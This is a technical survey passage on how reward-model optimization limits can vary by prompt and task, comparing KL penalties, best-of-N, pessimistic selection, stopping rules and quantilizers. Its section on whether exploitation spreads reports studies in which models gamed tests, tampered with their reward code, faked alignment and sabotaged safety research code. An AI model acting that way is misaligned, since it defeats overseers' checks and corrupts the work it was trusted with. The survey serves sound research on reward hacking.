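| Members | Typical error in the variance estimate | Responses per 1,000 whose variance looks at least ten times too small |
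|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 95 |
| 5 | 71% | 18 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.4 |

Adding reward models to an ensemble helps only if they are different enough. Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models were ten output layers on a single frozen network, each with 2,048 weights. The models differed substantially even in the score gap they gave between two responses to the same prompt, so they differed by more than an arbitrary constant added to each model's scores. But if the frozen network represented a good answer and a clever imitation of it in the same way, every output layer would give both the same score.

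Uncertainty estimates that are accurate at the start of training can become less accurate as the policy changes. The guarantee for Pan and colleagues' intervals applies to responses like those they held back for calibration, and they acknowledge that a large shift during training may make the intervals unreliable. Eisenstein and colleagues observed growing disagreement among ensemble members during training, which is a useful warning but may understate the error if the members extrapolate in the same way.

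Ono and colleagues repeated one of their checks throughout training and found that their measure continued to predict which scores would cross the group's average if they perturbed the whole reward model. The measure therefore still detected sensitivity to small changes, but a score can be insensitive to such changes and still be wrong. They also tested the measure against the gold model, using responses from the policy before reinforcement learning, and found more agreement where measured reliability was higher. With SignCert-PO, the reward model was also more accurate during training, averaging about 63% compared with 53% without an adjustment, partly because the policy stayed closer to familiar responses.

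### Getting better feedback instead

A developer who knows where the reward model is unreliable can collect better feedback there instead of limiting optimization. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. When their system compares pairs of responses during training, the ordinary reward model judges the pairs where its uncertainty is low, and a stronger but slower language model judges the rest. Sending the uncertain pairs to the stronger model worked considerably better on reward-model benchmarks than sending the same number of pairs at random, and it also improved the trained policies.

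Better feedback can help more than a tighter limit. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 4, the best β gave a net benefit of only 0.1. If a judge reduced the noise variance to 0.25, the net benefit could reach 0.4. On a prompt where the noise variance was already 0.25, even a perfect judge would raise the net benefit only from 0.4 to 0.5. Expensive judgments therefore help most on the noisiest prompts, if the judge is much more accurate there than the existing feedback.

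Routing relies on the same kind of uncertainty estimate as a penalty, so it shares one of its weaknesses. If the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair, the pair is never sent to the judge. Sending the judge a small random sample of confident pairs would show how often this happens.

Ono and colleagues also found that it helped to retrain the reward model after every 100,000 samples, so that it fitted the policy's current responses. On Pythia 1B, retraining without an uncertainty adjustment raised the win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, almost as high as SignCert-PO's 60.0%. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. Retraining clearly removed most of the collapse, but the results with retraining come from one run each, so the ranking of 57.6%, 60.0% and 62.3% is uncertain.

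Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model's structure so that it builds each score from a small number of non-negative features and represents uncertainty about both the features and their weights. They aim to make the reward model rely less on superficial properties such as length, so that it has fewer errors to exploit. They report less overoptimization than with standard reward models.

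### How much of this concerns differences between prompts

None of these studies isolates the effect of varying the limit between prompts:

| Study | The adjustment applies to | Comparison with a tuned uniform β |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Each response | Partial: with and without a small KL penalty |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Each response | Several penalty strengths |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Each response | No, but at similar KL divergence |
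| Pan and colleagues | Each response | No policy training |
| Singha | Each action in each state | No |
| Ono and colleagues | Each response | Yes for the two smaller models, with widely spaced values |
| Xu and colleagues | Each pair of responses | No: mainly with random routing |

Some methods treat prompts differently as a side effect. SignCert-PO uses one threshold for a whole batch, so it can reverse most of the updates on a prompt where all the scores are close together. Banerjee and colleagues' weighting gives a prompt a higher effective β when all its responses have uncertain scores.

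Their theory supports this. Suppose two prompts each have one possible improvement worth 1, and the noise in the estimated improvement has variance 1 on one prompt and 9 on the other. By their formulas, a policy that moves in proportion to the estimates has a 26% chance of lowering average true reward. Dividing each movement by its noise variance reduces the chance to 15%. A uniform limit would not reduce it in their model, because moving half as far on both prompts, for example, would halve gains and losses alike and leave the chance at 26%.

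The experiments are consistent with the theory but do not separate differences between prompts from differences between responses. When the range of possible scores was narrowed from 1–100 to 1–10, the variances became more alike and the method's advantage shrank. Ordinary training varied 4.5 times as much between runs as weighted training with the wider range, and 1.8 times as much with the narrower one. The narrower range also made the rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty, which may account for some of the drop.

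Pan and colleagues' formula comes closest to the best rule for a noisy reward. They state that it reduces to standard GRPO when the noise is the same for every response, but a factor remains that differs between prompts. If true quality has variance s² and the noise has variance σ², the effective penalty coefficient is

β · s · (1 + σ²/s²).

Apart from the factor s, which comes from GRPO's division by a standard deviation, this is the coefficient derived earlier.

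As published, however, the method would overestimate the noise. It calculates the standard deviation from the full width of each interval, but the normal distribution requires half the width, so the estimated noise variance is four times too large. Once the real noise variance exceeded a third of the variance in true quality, the method would treat the scores as uninformative and almost stop learning from the prompt. The intervals also measure how much human ratings vary for a given response, and this variation can be large even when the reward model predicts the average rating perfectly.

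A direct test would leave the reward scores unchanged and set one β for each prompt, based on how much the score gaps between its responses vary across reward models. It should compare this method with the best single β for all prompts at the same average KL divergence, and measure true quality separately on prompts where the gaps vary little and prompts where they vary a lot.

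## Stopping at a different point on each prompt or task

Best-of-N is the easiest method to limit prompt by prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, so drawing 4 responses to one prompt and 400 to another has no effect on any other prompt. In training, every prompt updates the same weights, so if a developer stops training on one task while training continues on others, the model's behavior on that task may keep changing.

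### How large N can be on one prompt

Suppose the reward model overrates some bad response so much that best-of-N returns it whenever it appears in the sample. If the reference model gives this response with probability p, best-of-N returns it with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, which is roughly Np while it is small. A developer who tolerates a 1% risk can choose N as follows:

| Reference probability of the bad response | Largest N within a 1% risk | Chance that the sample includes a good response with probability 5% |
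|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,005 | Almost 100% |

Capping N in best-of-N sampling limits rare responses more strictly than a KL budget does, because best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N. For example, best-of-19 stays within a KL budget of 2 nats and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most 0.002%. A trained policy with the same budget could give that response 18% of the time.

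Measuring p for a single prompt is difficult. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would have to inspect about 3,000 responses to the prompt and find no bad ones. In general, confirming a bound on p takes about 300 times as many responses as the N that the bound would justify. Developers therefore have to estimate p for a whole class of prompts, or use a selection rule that depends less on p.

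### Why best-of-N can get worse, and a pessimistic alternative

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's error on a prompt by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's responses. Best-of-N loses true reward when N is too small for the sample to contain a good response, but also when N is so large that selection concentrates on responses the reward model scores incorrectly. This second loss can be as large as about ε√N.

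They also prove a lower bound. For any N, some combination of reference model, reward model and true reward makes best-of-N lose at least about ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. All the error could be in 1% of responses, which the reward model overrates by 0.5. If these responses are 0.5 worse than the others but score slightly higher, a single draw loses 0.005 on average, while best-of-100 loses 0.32. The bound describes the worst case for each N, so it does not mean that every prompt gets worse as N grows.

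In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the best N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the range of the reward. C measures how rare good responses are, and ε measures the reward model's error. For example, if the ideal policy always gives one response, and the reference model gives it with probability q, then C = 1/q. N should therefore be larger for prompts where good responses are rare and smaller for prompts where the reward model is inaccurate. Developers seldom know either quantity, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, "especially on a per-prompt basis".

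Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of the limit. It replaces KL with χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The best policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by

max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where λ is a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, and it can't exceed about R/β, where R is the range of the reward. Extra samples only make the method follow this distribution more accurately.

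In the three-response example at the beginning, this rule does better than the KL penalty. At β = 0.072, B's share reaches zero while C's has risen only from 2% to 4.5%, and mean true quality is 0.878, compared with 0.862 at the best β under the KL penalty. Lowering β below 0.072 still moves probability from A to C, so the method does not correct the reward model's ranking.

The loss of true reward is at most on the order of

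ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. The resulting guarantee is, up to a constant factor, the best that any method can achieve with the same information. The formula reflects two of the three reasons for varying the limit, since β should be higher where the reward model is less accurate and lower where good responses are rarer. But a β that is four times too high or too low raises the sum of the three terms by only 75%, so a single β may be adequate for prompts whose ideal values differ by a modest factor.

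Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 samples left accuracy on grade-school mathematics 5.6% below the reference model's. InferenceTimePessimism left it 0.9% above, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%. The comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism, which used its best β while best-of-N used a fixed and very large N. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.

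Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this method is too conservative, since it limits every unusual response in the same way, including the good ones. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. A response on which the network does badly is probably unfamiliar to the reward model, so they subtract a penalty from its score. These are the accuracies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the best N and at N = 512:

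| Selection by | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The first row is good evidence against using one N for all tasks. With the same model, reward model and N, the score fell by 3 points on one set of problems and by almost 16 on another. More surprisingly, the last row shows that choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best on the two harder sets, so the right amount of selection by this reward model may have been close to none.

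### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the best N directly. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1 among the reference model's responses. The percentile of the response that best-of-N returns has density N·u^(N−1). If g(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward is therefore the integral of g(u)·N·u^(N−1). HedgeTune finds the N at which the derivative of this is zero:

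∫ g(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

Beyond that point, another sample lowers expected true reward. The algorithm needs true rewards only once, for a set of responses used to estimate g. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model or a language-model judge that would be too expensive to use on every response.

To see how much the choice of N matters, suppose true reward equals the percentile u except in a top group that the proxy overrates, where it is zero. Let the overrated group be 5% of responses on prompt A and 0.1% on prompt B. Expected true reward is N/(N+1) · a^(N+1), where a is the share of responses outside the group:

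| N | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on both | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 6 on both (best shared N) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 31 on both | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 4 on A and 31 on B | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Choosing N separately for each prompt raises the average from 0.72 to 0.78. Most of the gain comes from prompt B, for which the best shared N is too low.

HedgeTune could set a different stopping point for each prompt, but the main experiment didn't test that. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with 44 million parameters on preferences from a larger "gold" model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each reward model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and the researchers set one threshold per reward model for all the prompts. Where overoptimization occurred, an ordinary search over settings found the peak in true reward. Where the proxy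 conflicted with true reward from the start, the best choice was the reference model. HedgeTune itself found the peak in an artificial test with one prompt and 60,000 responses. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, a softer selection rule tuned by HedgeTune gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50 onwards.

The method also relies on a theorem that best-of-N's true reward has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose responses are correct if their proxy reward is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then 61% at N = 3, 7% at N = 30 and 63% at N = 1,000. Averaging over prompts with different errors could produce a similar curve, so a developer should plot the whole curve before trusting the first peak.

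The best setting also depends on what counts as quality. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. It fixes N, the number of candidates, at 75 and varies how randomly one is chosen. No single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. More random selection helped only modestly.

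### Most methods that choose N for each prompt save compute

Several recent methods vary N by prompt, but usually to avoid wasting samples. *AdaBoN* (2025) divides a fixed number of samples among prompts to maximize the total reward-model score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) chooses N by weighing reward against the resources used for generation.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, decide after each response whether to draw another. They use a result from economics about opening boxes with unknown prizes at a fixed cost. If c is the cost of a sample, the rule is to stop once the best score so far exceeds a threshold τ that satisfies

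E[max(0, v − τ)] = c,

where v is the score of a new response. At that threshold, the expected improvement from one more sample just pays for it. Their algorithm estimates τ while sampling, and it achieved the same reward-model score as ordinary best-of-N with 15–35% fewer responses.

A rule like this can make exploitation worse on noisy prompts. If scores have an exponential distribution with mean m, the threshold is m·ln(m/c) and the expected number of samples is m/c. Doubling the spread of the scores therefore doubles the expected number of samples, even if the extra spread is entirely noise. Kalayci and colleagues rescale each prompt's scores before applying the rule, which removes differences in units but doesn't correct a wrong ranking. They also aim to match the reward-model score of best-of-N, so saving a quarter of the samples doesn't mean the chosen responses exploit the reward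 model any less.

Best-of-Tails, a method from Hsu and colleagues, aims to prevent exploitation prompt by prompt. It keeps N fixed and adjusts the selection rule. When few responses score near the maximum, it uses weights close to the exponential ones of the KL penalty. When many do, it moves towards the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism. It kept its accuracy gains at large N, where best-of-N declined. But its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, so the method is least reliable when developers draw few samples to save compute. Hsu and colleagues suggest also using the estimate to choose N, with more samples for heavy-tailed prompts. This would save compute, but their own theory implies that those prompts call for caution.

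### A stopping rule for training

In training, the closest equivalent to choosing N is choosing when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski and colleagues, gives an exact form of the angle-based stopping rule mentioned earlier.

The derivation represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Expected reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so a policy and a reward function are both vectors. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing any part of the rewards that no policy can affect. A change to the policy is certain not to lower true reward if its direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy. Training should therefore stop at the first step where

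(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy vector).

The length of the proxy vector is the fastest rate at which proxy reward can rise. With θ = 10°, training stops when progress falls below 17% of that rate. The threshold is 50% for θ = 30° and 87% for θ = 60°.

Progress slows because the policy can't reduce an action's probability below zero. Once it reaches that limit, any further gain in proxy reward has to come from other changes, which may agree less well with the true reward. In the three-response example, this happens when the probability of B reaches zero and the only change left is to move probability from A to C.

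If the bound on θ is correct, true reward never falls before the stopping point. If proxy reward also has diminishing returns, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case. Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on grid worlds and other small artificial environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and in none with it.

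However, the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward function within the angle would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. It lost less reward when θ was small. If the true angle is larger than the bound, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no stopping rule.

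### What a separate bound for each task would require

For single responses to a prompt, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The original version weights every possible response equally, so gibberish would dominate. The same geometry works if each response is weighted by its reference probability. Distance then corresponds to χ² divergence, and developers can estimate the correlation from ordinary samples.

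In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.88, so θ is about 29° and training should stop when progress falls below 48% of the maximum. Progress stays at the maximum until B disappears, then drops to 4%. Training therefore stops when B disappears, at a true quality of 0.878, the highest on the path. Any positive correlation up to 0.999 would have given the same stopping point, so a rough estimate of reliability is enough here.

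A separate bound for each task would let training continue almost indefinitely on tasks with a nearly perfect checker and stop early on tasks with a weak reward model. With a single bound, the task with the least reliable reward would determine when training on the others stops.

The developer would need trustworthy judgments of several responses to each of many prompts, for every task. If the correlation on one task is 0.5 and the estimate is as precise as one from 100 independent judgments, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.65. That puts the stopping threshold between 76% and 94% of the maximum rate. A cautious developer would use 94% and give up more reward. A sample of 100 would also usually miss an error that affects one response in 1,000, so even a cautious estimate might be wrong about the responses that matter most. New tasks, or new kinds of prompts within a task, would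 need new judgments.

### Training on other tasks changes a stopped task

These requirements are possible to meet, but shared weights are a harder problem. In the theory, a policy can change in one state and stay the same in another, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. If a developer removes medical prompts from training when the true quality of the answers peaks, nothing in the training objective keeps the answers at that peak, and each update on mathematics can still change them, for better or worse.

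Ramesh and colleagues saw this when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three families of puzzles one after another, for 240 steps each. The model tended to forget earlier families, and the results depended on the order of the families. The best sequential run reached 41.1% accuracy on its worst task, while their method, which trains on all the families together, reached 46.3%. These tasks had automatic checkers, so the experiment measured forgetting rather than the return of exploitation, but the cause would be the same.

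One remedy is to keep a stopped task's prompts in the training data, with no reward and a KL penalty toward a copy of the model saved when the task stopped. The work on retaining mathematics during chat training used a similar penalty, and so did the last stage of GLM-5. But this adds overhead for every stopped task, and it only protects prompts similar to the stored ones. A developer could also train separate weights for each task, but would lose any benefit that training on one task has for the others.

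A simpler solution is to start training on the less reliable tasks later, so that all tasks can stop together. DeepSeek did this with R1, introducing preference rewards only for the last 400 steps. Each task can still get a different number of steps, and no later training disturbs the result.

### Dropping solved prompts and weighting tasks

GRPO already has a kind of stopping rule for each prompt, because a group in which every response passes gives no signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such prompts and samples others in their place. If a discarded prompt is sampled again after the model has started to fail on it, the rewards differ and the signal returns. This partly solves the problem of shared weights.

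A prompt counts as solved when the model's responses pass the checker. If the model has learned to pass a coding task by exploiting its tests, all its responses pass and the prompt is dropped as if the model had solved it properly. Nothing in training then penalizes the exploit. Dropping solved prompts saves compute and can prevent needless drift, but it does not detect exploitation.

Filtering out prompts that give no signal also changes the balance between tasks. Suppose a batch draws equally from two tasks, and 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's give no signal. After filtering, the first task makes up only 20% of the batch. Ramesh and colleagues correct for this by sampling more prompts from tasks that lose more of them, so that the filtered batch has the intended proportions.

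Their method, Multi-Task GRPO, also changes the proportions during training, giving more weight to tasks with low accuracy or slow improvement. In experiments with three and nine tasks, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with GRPO and at least 6 points higher than with DAPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science questions and abstract puzzles scored 12.6 points higher than with DAPO on the puzzles, its worst task. Weighting by accuracy alone was unstable, because almost all the weight moved to whichever task was worst at the time.

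These results show that developers can control how much training each task gets within one shared model, but the rule would be a poor way to prevent overoptimization. A task with an unreliable grader may improve slowly because the model has not yet found a way to exploit the grader. Multi-Task GRPO would give that task more weight until the model found an exploit, then reduce the weight once the proxy reward had risen. Ramesh and colleagues use automatic checkers and leave other kinds of reward as an open question. To guard against exploitation, the weights would have to depend on a measure of quality separate from the training reward, and fall when that measure stopped improving.

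### Whether learned exploitation spreads

The argument for a loose limit on reliable tasks assumes that exploitation there does little harm elsewhere. This is nearly true for best-of-N. Wahi notes that a single selection can exploit a scorer without lasting change to the model, while weight updates make the behavior reusable on other inputs. A shared prompt can also spread an exploit, because every later input uses the same instructions. In one production system that Wahi describes, an automatic revision of the instructions adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

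The strongest evidence about weights comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They told a pretrained model how to cheat on coding tasks, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to be aligned, and reasoned about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

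This shows that exploitation on one class of tasks can have broad effects, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the exploits, so cheating was much more likely than in a normal training run.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, found a much smaller effect. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which they had not trained it to tamper with. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.1%. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

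The 2025 study also contains evidence that behavior learned on one class of inputs may not fully spread to another. After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave when acting as an agent. In a separate experiment, the model was told in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It cheated just as much, but its broader misbehavior fell by 75–90%. The spread of misbehavior seems to depend on both how the model interprets the cheating and how much optimization pressure produced it.

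### Loose limits on inputs that seem safe

Coding tasks with automatic tests are an obvious candidate for a loose limit, but they are also where the Anthropic model learned to cheat. A developer who sets the limit from the tests' average reliability could reinforce an exploit that works on a small share of tasks. A strict penalty on medical prompts would limit some of the effects on medical answers, but not the effects on kinds of input missing from training.

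The earlier model of pass/fail graders can include this cost. Optimization on a prompt helps when a, the chance of a correct answer, is greater than c·b, where b is the chance of a wrong answer that the grader accepts and c is the harm it does. If each accepted wrong answer also does harm s on other tasks, the condition becomes

a > (c + s)·b.

With b = 0.5% and c = 2, as before, an s of 20 raises the break-even chance of a correct answer from 1% to 11%. Nobody has measured s, and the two Anthropic studies suggest it could vary greatly with the type of exploit and how training presents it. In the formula, spillover matters only if b is above zero, so a formal proof checker could justify a loose limit even if exploitation spreads easily, while ordinary software tests might not.

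Before loosening the limit on a class of tasks, a developer should find the worst graders in that class and either repair them or leave out the tasks they grade. During training, the developer should run independent checks on other tasks as well as those with the looser limit, because problems may appear on the other tasks first. Developers can be less cautious with best-of-N, as long as they don't later train on the selected responses.

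## Whether high stakes call for less optimization

A developer needs a reason beyond the greater potential for harm to limit optimization more tightly on high-stakes prompts. The potential benefit is usually greater on these prompts too, and if harm and benefit grow in the same proportion, the best amount of optimization pressure does not fall.

### When benefit and harm grow together

If the three responses at the beginning were about a subject so important that every true quality was ten times larger, mean true quality would also be ten times larger at every β. It would still peak near β = 0.04.

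The best pressure rises if moving away from the reference model has a cost that does not depend on the stakes, such as forgetting other skills. Suppose each nat costs 0.2 units of quality:

| Limit | Quality minus KL cost, ordinary stakes | Quality minus KL cost, stakes ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.743 | 7.43 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.784 | 8.20 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.751 | 8.50 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.602 | 7.66 |

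At ordinary stakes, the best of these settings is β = 0.1. At ten times the stakes, divergence matters less and β = 0.04 is better. However high the stakes, the best amount of pressure never exceeds the amount at which true quality peaks.

The normal model of a noisy reward gives a formula for this. If stakes multiply true quality by k but leave the proxy scores unchanged, the best coefficient is

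β · (1 + σ²/s²) / k,

where s² is the variance in true quality at ordinary stakes and σ² is the variance of the noise at that scale. A prompt with five times the stakes and a noise multiplier of five should therefore have the same coefficient as an ordinary prompt with a perfect reward.

Dividing by k is right only if the scores do not already reflect the stakes. They probably don't when a reward model learns from people's choices between two responses, because the gap between two scores then represents how consistently people prefer one response to the other. People might agree as consistently on which of two slogans is better as on which of two drug doses is better.

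### When harm grows faster than benefit

A correct answer about a drug dose may only save the user a call to a pharmacist, while a wrong answer could be fatal. In the earlier model of a pass/fail grader, suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 5% of the time and a wrong answer that the grader accepts 0.5% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an accepted wrong answer is worth −2, the average value once every answer passes is 0.73. Multiplying both the benefit and the harm by ten raises the average to 7.3. Multiplying only the harm by ten lowers it to −0.91, so the developer should not optimize on that prompt.

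When a reward model's scores vary, greater harm can be a reason to tighten the limit on optimization rather than avoid optimization entirely. If response C had a true quality of −2 instead of 0.4, with A and B unchanged, the best β would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.075. At −6, any optimization would lower mean true quality. In both examples, the right limit depends on the size of the harm relative to the benefit.

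### A fixed tolerance for harm

A hospital might require that expected harm stay below a fixed level, whatever the benefit. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed, provide a way to meet such a requirement. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. For a language model, this means ranking the reference model's responses by proxy reward.

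With q = 0.1, each response in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before and every other response becomes impossible. Expected harm is the sum of each response's probability times its harm. If harm is never negative, expected harm can therefore be at most ten times the reference model's. In general,

expected harm ≤ (reference model's expected harm) / q.

To keep expected harm within a tolerance T, the developer needs q to be at least the reference model's expected harm divided by T. For T = 0.01:

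| Reference model's expected harm | Smallest permitted q | Mean proxy score, in standard deviations above the reference mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.75 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 1 (no optimization) | 0 |
| 0.02 | None | – |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores. Multiplying the harm of every response by ten moves a prompt from the second row to the fourth, where the rule allows no optimization. In the last row, even the reference model exceeds the tolerance, so a tighter limit can't help and the system should decline the question or refer it to a person.

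If a developer has no idea which responses are harmful, the only protection is to cap how much more likely any response can become. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy with the same cap has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Best-of-10 also makes each response at most ten times as likely, but its mean proxy score is only 1.54 standard deviations above the reference mean, compared with 1.75 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A developer can come close to the quantilizer by drawing 100 responses and returning one of the best ten at random. This keeps the cap of ten exactly, but uses ten times as many samples as best-of-10.

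The rule leaves out benefit. A question about cancer treatment gets no more optimization than a trivial one with the same expected harm, even if a better answer could save a life. A fixed tolerance therefore makes most sense when somebody outside the conversation would suffer the harm, or when a law sets the limit.

### What the bound assumes about the reference model

The developer has to know the reference model's expected harm on the prompt, and rare disasters make this hard to estimate. An expected harm of 0.001 could come from a harm of 1 in one response out of a thousand, or from a harm of 1,000 in one response out of a million. In the second case, the developer would have to inspect about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

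*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on using a language model as the reference distribution, also warns that the model might imitate somebody who sincerely but mistakenly believes they are a good person. As q falls, the selected responses come from less typical parts of the distribution, which could include a deceptive AI pretending to be a human expert. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its reference model to the extent that it is more powerful. A reader replied that the relevant comparison is with systems that maximize the score outright. A quantilizer is an improvement on those if its reference distribution is safe.

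The guarantee also depends on which way the proxy can be wrong. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when responses can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. According to *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post on the same theory, other strategies are better when hidden benefits have no limit. If hidden losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation, depending on how large those losses can be. If hidden losses are also unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

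Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. If a system quantilizes ten successive actions at q = 0.1, a harmful plan that needs ten particular actions can become up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers. The developer should therefore apply the cap to the whole response or task, for the same reason that Cohen and colleagues count KL divergence over a whole episode.

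Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using human demonstrations as the reference. In all three, an agent trained to maximize the proxy exploited it and earned less true reward than the quantilizers did. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of the demonstrations on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee's assumptions held.

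### Risk aversion and the scale of the stakes

A risk-averse developer would give up some average quality to make very bad outcomes rarer or less severe. A common way to express this preference is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

Suppose a tightly limited policy gives answers worth 5 in 95% of cases and 2 in the rest. A loosely limited policy gives answers worth 6 in 95% of cases and −10 in the rest.

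| Fraction α | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.85 | 5.20 |
| 50% | 4.70 | 4.40 |
| 10% | 3.50 | −2.00 |
| 5% | 2.00 | −10.00 |

The loose limit has the better mean, but the tight limit has the better CVaR for any α below 65%.

Multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies every number in the table by ten and leaves the rankings unchanged. A developer who uses the same α everywhere therefore has no reason to set a tighter limit on high-stakes prompts. To set one, the developer would have to choose a smaller α for those prompts, which requires a separate argument.

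Some other measures of risk do depend on scale. Suppose the developer scores each limit by subtracting a hundredth of the variance from the mean. At ordinary stakes, the loose limit scores 5.08 and the tight one 4.85. When the stakes are ten times higher, the variance is a hundred times higher, and the loose limit scores 39.8 and the tight one 48.1. This kind of risk aversion makes sense if a large loss does disproportionate damage, for example by bankrupting a business that could survive ten smaller losses.

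The variability of outcomes matters as well as the size of the stakes. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the example of medicine, where uncertainty about complications and side effects can justify a more conservative treatment. It also points out that avoiding all action would be safe but useless.

### Two tests of risk-sensitive training

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. They started with models already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. Reinforcement learning used every response at first, so that the model could learn from successes, then gradually narrowed to the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. A single feedback controller from Ziegler and colleagues set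 β for all prompts.

In the published GPT-2 results, the risk-averse model scored higher than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic prompts. Each batch mixed responses to different prompts, so narrowing the batch to its lowest-scoring responses concentrated training on the riskiest prompts. The method therefore tends to apply more optimization pressure to riskier prompts, contrary to the intuition that high stakes call for less.

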